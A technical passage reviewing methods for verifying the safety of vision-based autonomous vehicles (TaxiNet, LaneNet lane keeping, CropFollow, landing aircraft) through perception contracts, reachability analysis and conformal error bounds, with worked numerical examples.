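A smaller alphabet gives a stricter assumption, because the machine has to be safe regardless of which events occur outside the alphabet. If the alphabet is too small, there may be no assumption that ensures safety.

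### The TaxiNet case

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses a picture of an airport taxiway to estimate the airplane's distance from the center line and its heading. The airplane must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35° of its direction. The coarsest model has three bands for position (left, center and right, with the center band reaching 2.7 m to either side) and three for heading (left, straight and right, with straight reaching about 11.7° to either side). The controller can turn left, turn right or go straight, and the model is safe when perception is perfect.

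An estimate can therefore take nine values, and the assumption determines which are acceptable for each actual position and heading. The model can reach only seven of the nine combinations without a violation. The last column of the table is calculated from the error probabilities that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured for one version of the network. It treats the position and heading errors as independent, as their model does.

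| Actual position, heading | Commands that cause a violation | Acceptable estimates | Chance that TaxiNet's estimate is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| center, straight | none | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| center, left | left | 6 of 9 | 99.8% |
| center, right | right | 6 of 9 | 89.6% |
| left, straight | left | 6 of 9 | 98.6% |
| right, straight | right | 6 of 9 | 87.9% |
| left, left | left, straight | 3 of 9 | 97.1% |
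| right, right | right, straight | 3 of 9 | 74.3% |

Each row is a requirement that testers can check on a single labeled image. Păsăreanu and colleagues call these local specifications and prove that any network meeting all of them also meets the weakest assumption. In the last row, for example, the airplane is in the right-hand band and points right, so the controller has to turn left. The three acceptable estimates are those that make it turn left, even though two of them get either the position or the heading wrong. The researchers suggest training networks toward this relaxed target instead of the exact values, but leave the experiment to future work. Their industry partner uses the specifications to help write requirements for the network.

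The table also shows that the network's errors are asymmetric, even though the requirements for left and right are symmetric. The network mistakes a right-pointing airplane for a straight one 38 percent of the time, but a left-pointing airplane only 4 percent of the time. Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* reports mean absolute errors of 1.185 m and 7.86° on 11,108 images, but these averages don't show this asymmetry.

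The airplane's actual position is not known during operation, so Păsăreanu and colleagues derive a second assumption from the camera-based estimates alone. It serves as a monitor that stops the system as soon as the sequence of estimates is no longer provably safe. In the coarsest model it has seven states, one for each row of the table. The monitor doesn't need to be given the actual position because the model is deterministic. It can calculate the position by dead reckoning from the known starting position and the commands, which the estimates determine. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the model is. The monitor would not detect a gust of wind that pushed the real airplane into another band.

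The method still works on finer grids. With 101 position bands, the model of the controller and dynamics has 92,709 states, the monitor has 301, and the computation takes 82 seconds on a laptop.

The larger difficulty is how often the monitor intervenes. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the probability of TaxiNet violating the assumption during a run approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. In the measured probabilities, an airplane that starts in the center and points straight ahead has a 29 percent chance of an estimate that makes it turn right. It then has a 26 percent chance of an unacceptable estimate, so the monitor stops almost 8 percent of these runs at the second estimate. Păsăreanu describes the monitor as safe but notes that it prevents the system from operating.

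The controller doesn't know the true state, so Miao and colleagues invert the contract to find every state x for which the observed estimate z lies in M(x). If the contract conforms, this set always contains the true state. The controller can then act as if the vehicle were in the riskiest state in the set, which allows the vehicle to keep driving instead of stopping.

### One step and the whole run

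A tolerable estimate is safe for one step. The guarantee extends to a whole run because the tolerable set changes as the car moves. With a ceiling of 1.27 on V, the car at 0.9 m can steer fully left twice, which brings V to 1.06 and then to 1.25. A third time would bring it to 1.47, so after the second step the tolerable set excludes every estimate that causes full left steering.

A one-step condition can also reject errors that would never cause harm, even over many steps. Suppose the distance estimate is always correct and the heading-difference estimate is wrong by up to 0.1 rad either way. The strict condition, under which V may not rise, rejects this error for an aligned car anywhere within 62 cm of the center. But a car that starts centered and aligned never gets further out than 62 cm with this error, so it stays more than a meter from the lane edge. Its sideways movement per step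 is 0.28 · sin(e − arctan(0.45·y / 2.8)), where e is the error in the heading-difference estimate, and beyond 62 cm this is negative for every e up to 0.1.

For systems without such a simple formula, *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) computes the tolerance over a whole run. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats safety as a game in which an opponent picks the perception error at every moment, within fixed bounds, and tries to make the vehicle fail. The method calculates how close to failure a perfect opponent can bring the vehicle from each starting state. If that opponent cannot make the vehicle fail from a given state, the vehicle is safe from there for the whole time horizon.

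Lin and colleagues also studied an aircraft that follows a center line by camera, this time at 5 m/s for 20 seconds with a limit of 10 m to either side. They collected a network's errors on simulated runway images and widened the bounds to include a growing share of them. The aircraft was provably safe with bounds that covered up to 99.68 percent of the errors. At 99.7 percent, the proof failed for the original controller but still succeeded with other settings of its two gains. When the controller reacted too strongly to the distance estimate, the aircraft overcorrected and left the runway. Too strong a reaction to the heading estimate could let it drift off while it appeared to be aligned.

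The proof doesn't cover the remaining 0.32 percent of errors, or about one in 300. If the camera delivered ten images per second and the errors were independent, a 20-second run would have almost an even chance of including at least one error the proof doesn't cover. One large error wouldn't necessarily cause a failure, but the theorem would no longer apply to that run.

The tolerable set is derived from an invariant and contains the acceptable estimates in each state. Lin and colleagues instead start from a bound on the error and find the set of states from which the vehicle is safe. They don't have to guess a good invariant, which is an advantage given the trouble at the lane center. But they use the same error bound in every state, although perception errors usually depend on the state. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic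 Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of motion blur at high speed. They split the states into regions with separate bounds. On a standard test problem, an underpowered car on a hill, this produced much smaller reachable sets than bounds that vary only with time.

Random testing is a poor way to find the worst-case perception errors. Lin and colleagues simulated a rover among obstacles, with 10,000 runs from each starting state and random errors within the bounds. The runs missed many states from which the worst sequence of errors leads to a collision. A set-based verification tool overestimated the unsafe region, making it 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as their own method did.

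Tolerance can also be a length of time, as with the rover. In the dark, its position error grows by up to 0.1 m per second and its heading error by up to 0.02 rad per second, until it switches on its headlights and both errors return to zero. For each state, Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover can safely drive without light, and used the result to decide when to switch the headlights on.

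### Requirements written before the network exists

A requirement derived from the controller alone is valid for every network and in all weather. An unrepresentative data set can't distort it, and engineers can replace the network without repeating the analysis. They do have to repeat it when they change the controller, because the tolerance depends on the controller as well as the vehicle. If no available network meets the requirement, changing the controller's gains may relax it, as it did for Lin and colleagues' aircraft.

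The requirement may have no relation to the accuracy a network can achieve. No lane detector can achieve an accuracy of 0.0016 rad at the lane center, and the car doesn't need it. TaxiNet's 74 percent in the last row of the table is a more serious failure, because a wrong command in that state takes the model outside its limits on the next move. Finding either problem requires comparing the requirement with measured errors.

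A requirement can also be too weak. In the center of the lane or the taxiway, any estimate is acceptable, so training a network only to meet the requirement would not reward accuracy there. The network might then fail with a controller that reacts more strongly. A coarse model also hides errors. The center band in the TaxiNet model is 5.4 m wide, so an estimate that is wrong by 5 m can count as correct. The assumption can't establish whether the real airplane could tolerate such an error, because that is a question of how accurately the model represents the airplane.

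## Fitting contracts whose size is set by the safety requirement

For each state, Hsieh and colleagues allow a ball of estimates that lies inside the tolerable set. They use labeled data to set the ball's center and the safety requirement to limit its size. The resulting map satisfies correctness by construction. They assess conformance separately by counting how many real estimates fall inside the ball.

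The 2021 version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues), calls the map an abstraction of the perception system, meaning a simpler model that allows everything the real system does. The 2022 version calls it an approximate abstraction because nobody can prove that the ball contains every estimate LaneNet might return.

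### Fitting the center and computing the radius

The method first divides the invariant I into cells X_1 to X_N. For the car, a cell is a rectangle of offsets and headings, such as y from 0.9 to 1.2 m and θ from 12° to 15°. In cell X_i the contract is

M(x) = {z : ‖z − (A_i · m*(x) + b_i)‖ ≤ r_i}

where m*(x) is the true value and the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The matrix A_i and the vector b_i turn the true value into the center of the ball, and r_i is the radius. For the car, A_i has four entries and b_i has two, so seven numbers describe each cell. With 40 cells, 280 numbers take the place of LaneNet in the safety proof.

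An algorithm named ComputeAAP runs once per cell:

1. Collect pairs (z*, z) of true value and estimate from images whose true state lies in X_i.
2. Use linear regression to find the A_i and b_i that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the estimates z and the centers A_i · z* + b_i.
3. Pass A_i and b_i to a second algorithm, MinDist, which returns the radius r_i.

MinDist doesn't use the images. It looks for a state x, an estimate z and a next state x′ that minimize

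‖z − (A_i · m*(x) + b_i)‖

subject to three constraints: x lies in X_i, x′ = f(x, g(z)), and x′ lies outside I. The minimum, r*, is the distance from the center to the nearest unsafe estimate in the worst state of the cell. The ball is safe as long as its radius is smaller than r*.

The second constraint contains the controller, a program with branches. A program-analysis tool can turn each branch into an equation relating the estimate to the action. The Stanley controller has three branches, one for normal steering and one for each steering limit. Hsieh and colleagues gave the resulting problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver.

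A numerical solver may stop slightly above the true minimum r*. It returns a value r̂ ≥ r* and a bound bnd with r̂ − r* < bnd. MinDist returns r̂ − bnd, which is always below r*, so stopping the solver early makes the ball smaller but never unsafe. For example, if the true minimum is 0.1419 and the solver stops at 0.1425 with a bound of 0.002, the radius is 0.1405.

If the solver proves that the constraints have no solution, no estimate is unsafe anywhere in the cell, and MinDist returns an infinite radius. The published pseudocode returns infinity for every outcome other than "optimal" and "suboptimal". An implementation should check that the solver proved the constraints infeasible, because solvers also stop when they run out of time, and an infinite radius would then be unproven.

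### Why the map preserves the invariant

For any state x in I, every estimate z in M(x) keeps the system in I. The cells cover I, so x lies in some cell X_i, and the distance from z to the center is at most r_i, which is less than r*. If z led out of I, then x, z and the next state would satisfy all three constraints of MinDist, so r* could be no larger than the distance from z to the center, which is a contradiction. If the radius is infinite, the cell has no unsafe estimates, so the claim holds.

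The proof holds for any A_i and b_i, whether or not they come from the regression, because MinDist computes the radius for whatever center it receives.

The second proposition in the 2022 paper claims slightly more than the algorithm guarantees. It states that the ball for a state x contains no estimate that would be unsafe in *any* state of the same cell. A counterexample is a cell with y from 0.9 to 1.2 m and θ from −3° to 3°, an unbiased center, and the requirement that V = √(d² + ψ²) never rises. The ball for a car at y = 0.9 that points 3° back toward the center line contains the estimate (−0.9, 0.17), which makes V fall for that car but rise for a car at the same offset that points 3° outward. The proposition is therefore false as printed, but the safety proof needs only that the ball for x contains no estimate that is unsafe in x itself. *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous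 Systems*, Hsieh's 2023 doctoral dissertation, states the proposition in this weaker form.

For the car, the researchers replace the condition "x′ lies outside I" with "V is larger in x′ than in x" instead of writing down an invariant. Hsieh justifies this by noting that every set of the form V ≤ c is then an invariant. The grid stops at headings of 15° (0.262 rad), so the largest such set it covers is V ≤ 0.262, which contains only cars within 26 cm of the lane center.

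A differently scaled V would fit the grid better. If V weights 15° of heading and 1.2 m of offset equally, it still never increases under perfect perception, and its largest level set inside the grid is an ellipse that extends to an offset of 1.2 m.

### One radius, worked through

Put the car at y = 0.9 m and θ = 0 and suppose the center is unbiased, so that it coincides with the true value (−0.9, 0). If V may not rise, the unsafe estimates are those above the curve ψ = −arctan(0.45 · d / 2.8), which make the car steer left. The point of the curve nearest to the center is (−0.878, 0.140), which gives

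r* = √(0.022² + 0.140²) = 0.142

This limit is for one state, but a cell's radius must be safe for every state in the cell. In the cell with y from 0.9 to 1.2 m and θ from −3° to 3°, the worst state is the one just calculated. The radius is therefore just under 0.142 throughout the cell, although an aligned car at 1.2 m could tolerate 0.188.

Now suppose the regression finds that, on average, the module reports distances 10 percent too short and heading differences 0.02 rad too high. The center for the same state moves to (−0.81, 0.02), closer to the curve, and the largest safe radius drops to 0.108. If the module instead reports distances 10 percent too long and heading differences 0.02 rad too low, the center moves to (−0.99, −0.02) and the radius grows to 0.176. The two modules are equally inaccurate in this state, but the second errs toward steering right, which is safe for a car left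 of the center.

### Meters and radians in one ball

The ball has the same radius in every direction, but one of its axes is in meters and the other in radians. If the heading difference is correct, the car at 0.9 m can tolerate a distance estimate up to 0.9 m too close to the center. The ball allows only 0.14 m, because the limit on the heading difference sets the radius for both axes. An estimate of (−0.7, 0) therefore lies outside the contract, although it changes the steering angle by only 0.03 rad and the car still turns toward the center.

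Hsieh and colleagues note that their method also works with other norms and with linear changes of coordinates. Near the lane center, the controller steers about 0.16 rad per meter of distance. If the norm uses the same ratio, the ball becomes an ellipse that extends 0.64 m in distance and 0.10 rad in heading. The ellipse extends 0.04 rad less in heading than the circle but half a meter more in distance, and its area is about three times as large.

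Whether the ellipse also contains more real estimates depends on which kind of error LaneNet makes more often. Engineers can try several scalings on the data without affecting correctness, because MinDist recomputes the radius each time. No scaling recovers the whole tolerable set, because that set is unbounded on one side and a ball with a finite radius is bounded under any norm.

### What the data determine

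The contract depends on the data only through the average error in each cell, so two perception modules with the same average error in a cell get the same center and radius there, even if one is ten times noisier. The noisier module has a lower conformance rate.

The guarantee of correctness prevents the radius from growing to include an outlying estimate, however often that estimate occurs, because a larger ball would include an unsafe estimate. Miao and colleagues therefore say that researchers validate the conformance of these maps on data and verify their correctness with program analysis.

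*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), describes the method as always satisfying correctness and maximizing conformance with the collected data. The method maximizes conformance only in its choice of radius. Once the center is fixed, no larger ball around it is safe, but the regression doesn't choose the center to maximize conformance, so a different center can conform better to the data.

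For the car at 0.9 m, for example, moving the center 0.2 directly away from the nearest unsafe estimate takes it from (−0.9, 0) to about (−0.93, −0.20). The distance to the unsafe region also grows by 0.2, so the radius rises from 0.142 to 0.342. By the triangle inequality, the new ball contains the entire old ball, so its conformance rate can't be lower. The drawback is that the center no longer shows the network's average error. Hsieh and colleagues wanted a map that people can read, and a center fitted by regression makes it easy to see which way LaneNet is biased in each part of the lane.

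Averages are also sensitive to gross errors. Suppose that LaneNet is exactly right in nine images out of ten, but in the tenth it detects the neighboring lane instead and its distance estimate is off by 4 m. For a car at y = 0.9 with θ = 0, the average could then be at (−0.5, 0), where the largest safe radius is 0.079. The nine exact estimates are 0.4 away from this center, so they fall outside the ball and the conformance rate is zero. A regression that minimizes absolute instead of squared errors would leave the center at the true value and give a rate of 90 percent, without affecting the safety proof.

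### The lane-keeping study

According to the researchers' code repository, *Approximated Abstract Perception Experiments*, a script collected the labeled pairs by placing the simulated car at specified true states, without driving it there, and recording the vision pipeline's output. This covers the grid evenly, including states that a well-controlled car rarely visits.

Hsieh and colleagues report using at least 300 images per cell to fit the center. That is plenty for fitting six numbers, so more images would hardly change the contract. The 2022 paper gives the same minimum for measuring the conformance rate, where a large sample matters much more than it does for the fit.

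All three grids divide the offset into eight intervals of 0.3 m and differ only in how finely they divide the heading. The times below are for fitting a whole grid.

| Grid | Cell size | Three road types | Two-lane road only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 0.3 m × 6° | 271 s | 364 s |
| 8 × 10 | 0.3 m × 3° | 617 s | 765 s |
| 8 × 20 | 0.3 m × 1.5° | 1,097 s | 1,351 s |

A cell takes about 7 to 10 seconds, and since the cells are independent, several computers could share the work.

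The heatmaps of Hsieh and colleagues color each cell by its conformance rate, which exceeds 90 percent in several cells on the finest grid. The rate is low in the patch around the lane center and in the two corners where the car is near the lane edge and faces outward.

The low rates in the corners have a different cause from the patch in the middle. With an unbiased center, the cell with y from 0.9 to 1.2 m and θ from 12° to 15° outward has a radius of 0.164, compared with 0.142 for an aligned car at the same offset, so the requirement is no stricter in the corner. The low rate there must come from LaneNet, whose estimates either scatter widely or are biased on average toward the unsafe side.

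Finer grids raised the rates, and the researchers give two reasons. A linear function fits the network's behavior better over a smaller range, and a smaller cell may exclude the worst state, which allows a larger radius. The second effect is modest for these grids if the centers are unbiased. At the largest outward headings and offsets from 0.9 to 1.2 m, the radius grows from 0.155 to 0.164 to 0.170 as the heading intervals shrink from 6° to 1.5°. For an aligned car at the same offsets, it stays at 0.142 on all three grids, because the worst state is always the one with the smallest offset. Halving the offset interval on the coarsest grid would raise the radius in the outer half of the corner cell from 0.155 to 0.176. These figures suggest that better centers explain much of the measured improvement, and that refining the offset intervals would have been more useful than refining the heading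 intervals.

Neither direction helps at the lane center. Any cell that touches the point y = 0, θ = 0 has a radius of at most zero. On the two coarser grids, such cells cover an area 60 cm wide and 6° high, and on the finest grid the height is 3°. Smaller cells shrink this area but never eliminate it. A ceiling on V avoids the problem, and Hsieh shows that any ceiling from 1.23 up to 2.0 would separate the starting states from the unsafe ones.

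The rates also rose when Hsieh and colleagues tested only on two-lane roads, since LaneNet's estimates vary less under fewer conditions and more of them fit into the same ball. It is unclear whether the contract was refitted for these roads. The paper describes the two-lane images as a second test set, which would leave the contract unchanged, but lists separate computing times for them, which suggests a second fit. A second fit could also have raised the rates by improving the centers.

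### Driving with the contract in place of the camera

To see whether the map behaves like LaneNet in a moving car, the researchers ran 50 three-second simulations, starting 0.6 to 0.9 m from the lane center with headings within 3°. They used the contract with the coarsest grid, which had the lowest conformance rates. At each step, the simulator picked a random estimate from M(x) and passed it to the controller. They repeated the runs from the same starting states with LaneNet and with perfect perception.

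Runs with the contract and runs with LaneNet deviated from runs with perfect perception in similar ways. V calculated from the controller's estimates was similar in the two cases, and V calculated from the true states was even more similar. Steering changes the car's position only gradually, so it is unsurprising that differences between individual estimates partly average out.

The comparison is reassuring about typical behavior, but it only weakly tests whether the contract ensures safety. The contract allows the worst estimate in the ball at every step, while the simulation drew estimates at random. The runs also began in a part of the lane where the method works fairly well. With perfect perception, a car covers three-quarters of the distance to the center in 3 seconds, so it would end up in the innermost cells, some of which may have an empty set. Hsieh and colleagues don't explain which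 estimate the controller received when the set was empty.

### Checking the code

The optimization uses formulas, but the car runs a program that can differ from them. For instance, the program calculates the arctangent term with the C function atan2 to avoid dividing by zero. Hsieh and colleagues therefore checked their result again with CBMC, a tool that examines all possible inputs of a C program up to a set number of steps.

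Each contract is written as a C function with a precondition and a postcondition. The precondition requires the state to lie in one of the cells. The function returns an arbitrary value, which the postcondition restricts to the ball for that state. Together with the C code for the Stanley controller and the bicycle model, this function forms a complete program in which the contract replaces the camera and the network. CBMC confirmed for each fitted contract that V never rises in one step. The same function could be used with a more detailed controller or vehicle model, as long as CBMC can handle the code.

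### Following rows of corn

The second case study is CropFollow, the vision system of a small farm robot that drives under the leaves between two rows of crops. The robot steers by turning its body at a chosen rate, like a tracked vehicle. Its perception module is ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. The estimate has the same form as the car's, with a distance from the middle of the row and a heading difference.

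The row is 0.76 m wide, so the robot hits the plants when it is more than 0.38 m off center. At headings beyond 30°, the network becomes so inaccurate that the robot may not recover. The researchers covered offsets up to 0.228 m and headings up to 30° with grids of 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 cells. They used five simulated fields, three with corn and two with tobacco, each at a different stage of growth. Apart from the diagonal band, the rates were low in two corners, as they were for the car. The rates rose on finer grids.

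The safety requirement in this study is that V = |ψ + arctan(K · d / v)| must not rise, where V measures how far the robot's heading is from the one the controller aims for. Meeting this requirement doesn't always keep the robot out of the plants. With K = 0.1 and v = 1 m/s, the target heading at the edge of the row is only 2.2° toward the middle, so a robot that starts in the middle and points 10° outward could keep V constant until it reaches the plants about two and a half seconds later. The proof that V doesn't rise rules out a collision only for robots that start within about 2.2° of the target heading. Correctness for a chosen V guarantees safety only if the level sets of V contain no unsafe states, and most of the level sets here contain some.

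### Where the method reaches its limits

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. An aircraft's position and orientation have six components, and dividing each into eight intervals would give 262,144 cells. At 7 seconds and 300 images per cell, the fit would take three weeks on one computer and need almost 79 million images, even if the optimization became no harder.

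To slow this growth, Hsieh and colleagues divided the plane of estimates into four quadrants and each quadrant into eight bands by the value of V. They tried three norms to shape the bands, with suitable scaling, and found low rates in the same places as before. The number of bands doesn't depend on the number of variables, but the number of quadrants doubles with each added variable, so six variables would need 512 regions. However, regions this large contain very different states, and the worst state in a region determines the radius for every state in it.

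Hsieh also suggests using symmetry. The car's dynamics and controller are symmetric between left and right, so one could require the contract to be symmetric too and fit only half the cells. This would be safe, because MinDist would still check the radius, but it could reduce conformance, since a network's errors may not share the vehicle's symmetry. TaxiNet, for example, has very different error rates for airplanes pointing left and right.

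The problem is harder when the fitted center is itself unsafe. If it is an unsafe estimate in even one state of a cell, the minimum distance is zero, subtracting the solver's error bound makes the radius negative, and the set is empty throughout the cell. For example, suppose a cell covers offsets from 0 to 0.3 m and the heading-difference error averages just 0.008 rad, or about half a degree, to the left. The fitted center is then unsafe for an aligned car within 5 cm of the lane center, so the contract accepts no estimate even at 30 cm, where the controller could tolerate an error six times as large. The 2021 and 2022 papers both propose smaller cells near the lane center, so that an unsafe center would empty the set over a smaller region. Hsieh's dissertation proposes searching for the invariant and the contract together, since much of the problem comes from fixing a strict requirement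 before looking at the data.

A ball is also convex, meaning it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. If a network's safe estimates form two separate clusters, a single ball must either include everything between them or leave one out. Hsieh names decision trees as a more flexible alternative, and Astorga and colleagues learn if-then formulas of this kind for the same car.

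## Fitting contracts whose size is set by the observed errors

A ball sized by the safety requirement may leave out most of the estimates the perception module returns. Li and colleagues instead choose what share of the observed estimates the contract must contain and make the ball just large enough for that share. The data determine both the center and the radius. They use the safety requirement only afterward, to check whether the vehicle is safe with every estimate in the ball.

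### LearnContract

The LearnContract algorithm runs the perception module but does not require access to its internals. It takes as input a set of states, a range of operating conditions and a target conformance rate.

1. Choose the number of samples, using a statistical formula that depends on the desired precision and confidence.
2. Draw that many pairs of state and operating conditions at random.
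3. Run the perception module on the image for each pair and record the estimate z_i.
4. Fit the center function M_c by ordinary regression of the estimates on the states.
5. Compute the residual r_i = |z_i − M_c(x_i)|, the distance between each estimate and its fitted center.
6. Fit the radius function M_r to the residuals by quantile regression, at a level slightly above the target rate.

The contract M(x) is the ball around M_c(x) with radius M_r(x). For the landing aircraft, Li and colleagues aimed for a rate of 90 percent with a margin of 1 percentage point, so they fitted the radius at a level of 91 percent, on 40,000 samples. For the racing drone, whose perception is very sensitive to fog and light, they set a target of 70 percent, a level of 72 percent and a minimum of 5,756 samples. When no more data can be collected, the same formula gives the margin instead of the number of samples.

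The aircraft's estimate consists of three positions in meters and two angles in radians. If a single ball covered all five numbers, the position errors would determine its size, and any radius above π would allow every possible angle. The paper defines the contract as one ball but plots it one dimension at a time, which suggests separate radii. Separate radii solve the problem of units, but if each covers 91 percent of its own errors, as few as 55 percent of the estimates could lie within all five. To guarantee 91 percent jointly, each radius would have to cover 98.2 percent.

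### Ten residuals, worked through

Ordinary regression predicts the average residual, and a ball with the average residual as its radius would miss a large share of the estimates. Quantile regression instead looks for a radius that a chosen share q of the residuals do not exceed. It minimizes

(1 − q) · Σ (M_r(x_i) − r_i) over residuals below the radius + q · Σ (r_i − M_r(x_i)) over residuals at or above it

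With q = 0.85, the loss is 0.15 per centimeter of unused radius and 0.85 per centimeter of missing radius. If the radius is the same everywhere, increasing it slightly raises the loss by 1 − q per centimeter for every residual below the radius and lowers it by q per centimeter for every residual above. These effects balance when a fraction q of the residuals lies below the radius, so the loss is smallest when the radius equals the q-quantile of the residuals.

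This example uses ten images of a car that is 0.1 to 1.0 m left of the lane center and points straight ahead. To keep it one-dimensional, we assume that the heading-difference estimate is correct and that the fitted center equals the true distance. The second column lists invented errors in the distance estimate, which tend to grow toward the lane edge. The other columns give the radii that minimize the loss at q = 0.85, first for a constant and then for a straight line.

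| Offset | Residual | Constant radius | Radius that depends on the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 2 cm | 16 cm | 3 cm |
| 0.2 m | 5 cm | 16 cm | 5 cm |
| 0.3 m | 4 cm | 16 cm | 7 cm |
| 0.4 m | 6 cm | 16 cm | 9 cm |
| 0.5 m | 5 cm | 16 cm | 11 cm |
| 0.6 m | 16 cm | 16 cm | 13 cm (too small) |
| 0.7 m | 9 cm | 16 cm | 15 cm |
| 0.8 m | 12 cm | 16 cm | 17 cm |
| 0.9 m | 19 cm | 16 cm (too small) | 19 cm |
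| 1.0 m | 14 cm | 16 cm | 21 cm |

The line sets the radius to 1 cm plus 20 cm per meter of offset. Its loss is 7.2, compared with 13.2 for the constant radius. Both radii cover nine of the ten estimates, so they have the same conformance rate.

The two radii differ in the safety check. If V must not rise, the distance estimate must not place the car on the other side of the center line, so it may err toward the center by at most the car's offset. At an offset of 10 cm, the constant radius of 16 cm fails and the line's radius of 3 cm passes. The constant radius fails everywhere within 16 cm of the center, and the line fails only within 1.25 cm. With a constant radius, errors at the lane edge make the contract incorrect in the middle of the lane, where the module rarely makes such errors. If V only has to stay below the ceiling of 1.27, both radii are safe at all ten offsets.

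Another drawback of the constant is that, with more images, it would miss mostly estimates near the edge, where the module is least accurate, while containing nearly every estimate near the center. A straight line reduces this effect but may not remove it, because quantile regression sets the share of covered estimates only on average over the sampled states. In a state where the true spread rises above the fitted line, the share is lower.

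### Counting frames and counting runs

After the fit, Li and colleagues replace perception with M and compute reachable sets with Verse, a Python library for reachability analysis. The contract is correct if the reachable set at each time step lies inside the box the aircraft must be in then. If any set extends outside its box, they narrow the starting states and operating conditions and fit M again.

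A contract that holds for 91 percent of images can still fail many times in one flight. In the 30 simulated landings under conditions that had passed the check, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates (98.6 percent) lay in the contract's set, which leaves an average of about 14 per landing outside it. The safety theorem assumes that every estimate is inside, yet all 30 landings met the requirement. For the drone, the rate was 72.4 percent on the fitting data and 93.6 percent along 20 simulated flights, all of which stayed inside the computed reachable set. These flights and landings probably succeeded mainly because a single bad estimate moves an aircraft very little before the next image arrives, which the theorem does not take into account.

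### Conformal bounds for whole runs

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) treat each run, rather than each image, as one data point. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution. Suppose engineers record 19 runs and note the largest perception error in each. If a new run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it exceeds all 19 earlier values is at most 1 in 20, so the largest of those values bounds the error throughout the new run with at least 95 percent probability. In general, with N runs and an allowed failure probability α, the bound is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α),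 rounded up, when the runs' largest errors are sorted in increasing order.

Like Waite and colleagues before them, Geng and colleagues divide the states into regions and compute a bound η_i for each. A run's score in a region is its largest error during the time it spends there. Each region receives a share α_i of the total failure probability α. The probability that a run breaks the bound somewhere is at most the sum of the shares, which gives

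P(the error stays within η_i whenever the state is in region i, throughout the run) ≥ 1 − α

Here, M(x) is the ball around the true value with radius η_i. Reachable sets computed with this M contain a random run with probability at least 1 − α.

This is a much stronger condition than requiring the same percentage of estimates to be inside their sets. If each run has 90 images and the errors are independent, 99.94 percent of the estimates must be inside their sets for 95 percent of runs to be free of misses. The guarantee also applies to the vehicle as a whole, unlike Li and colleagues' conformance rate.

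The guarantee holds only if the calibration runs have the same controller and the same distribution of starting states as later runs, so a new controller requires new runs. LearnContract samples states directly, so engineers can keep its map when they change the controller. The probability is also over random starting states. The 5 percent of runs without a guarantee could all begin in the same region of the starting set, and a vehicle that starts there would have no guarantee.

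Geng and colleagues also do not fit a center. If a module always reads 10 cm too far to the left, LearnContract moves the center by 10 cm and can keep the radius small, whereas the conformal bound must be at least 10 cm. Fitting a center on separate runs and then applying the conformal step to the residuals would combine the advantages of both methods.

### Choosing the regions

With more regions, the contract can follow the errors more closely, but each region gets a smaller share of the failure probability and so needs more data. If the total is 5 percent, split equally, each region needs at least 59 runs through it when there are three regions and 139 when there are seven. With fewer runs, the required position is past the last value and the bound is infinite.

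The preliminary work by Waite and colleagues divided the states along one dimension and gave every region the same share. Geng and colleagues allow cuts in several dimensions and unequal shares, and choose both by minimizing

Σ over regions i, Σ over samples in region i: γ^t · w_i · η_i

Here t is the time step of the sample, w_i is the number of samples in the region, and γ is 0.9 or slightly more. Each factor is a rule of thumb for how much a bound enlarges the later reachable sets. Early errors count most because over-approximation accumulates, and at γ = 0.9 a sample at step 20 has only 12 percent of the weight of one at step 0. Regions that the vehicle visits often also count more, and the number of samples enters twice because the formula both sums over the samples and multiplies by their number. The loss stands in for the actual reachable sets, which would take far too long to compute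 for every candidate.

The minimization uses a genetic algorithm that starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest by combining and randomly changing the sets it kept. The researchers use one group of runs to choose the cuts and another to compute the bounds. Without this separation, the algorithm could pick regions where the recorded errors happened to be small, and the bounds would be too low for new runs.

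Some regions contain no data. Geng and colleagues merge each of them with the neighboring region that has the lowest bound. Nobody has measured the errors in these regions, but the guarantee concerns actual runs, which rarely enter them. If the reachable set enters such a region, that may be only because it is an over-approximation.

Their first test is Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. A network trained on unblurred images estimates the car's position from blurred grayscale images. Of 4,000 runs, the researchers used 500 to choose the cuts, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 for testing. Each region in this table has an equal share of the 5 percent.

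| Bounds | Total width of the reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 95.1% | 116 h |
| 3 regions | 6.072 | 95.3% | 100 h |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 95.4% | 107 h |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 h |
| Varying with time only (best of four) | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 h |

Using seven regions reduces the total width by 21 percent compared with the best time-varying bounds, but using two or three regions does worse than those bounds. The study doesn't report a result for a single bound that applies everywhere and at all times. The closest case is two regions, and going from two to seven cuts the width by more than half. More regions take more computing time, because a reachable set that straddles a boundary splits into branches that the software has to follow separately.

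The second test is on a one-tenth-scale model racing car that uses a laser scanner to take a corner. State-based bounds are only slightly better than time-based ones here. The best division has nine regions and a total reachable area of 2.456 m², compared with 2.469 m² for the best time-based bounds, and it raises the verified distance to the nearest wall from 20 cm to 21 cm. The state-based bounds held in 97.5 percent of the test runs, more than the required 95 percent, so they were wider than necessary. The researchers attribute this to adding up the regions' failure probabilities, which overstates the risk when one run breaks several bounds.

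### A learned error bound inside the planner

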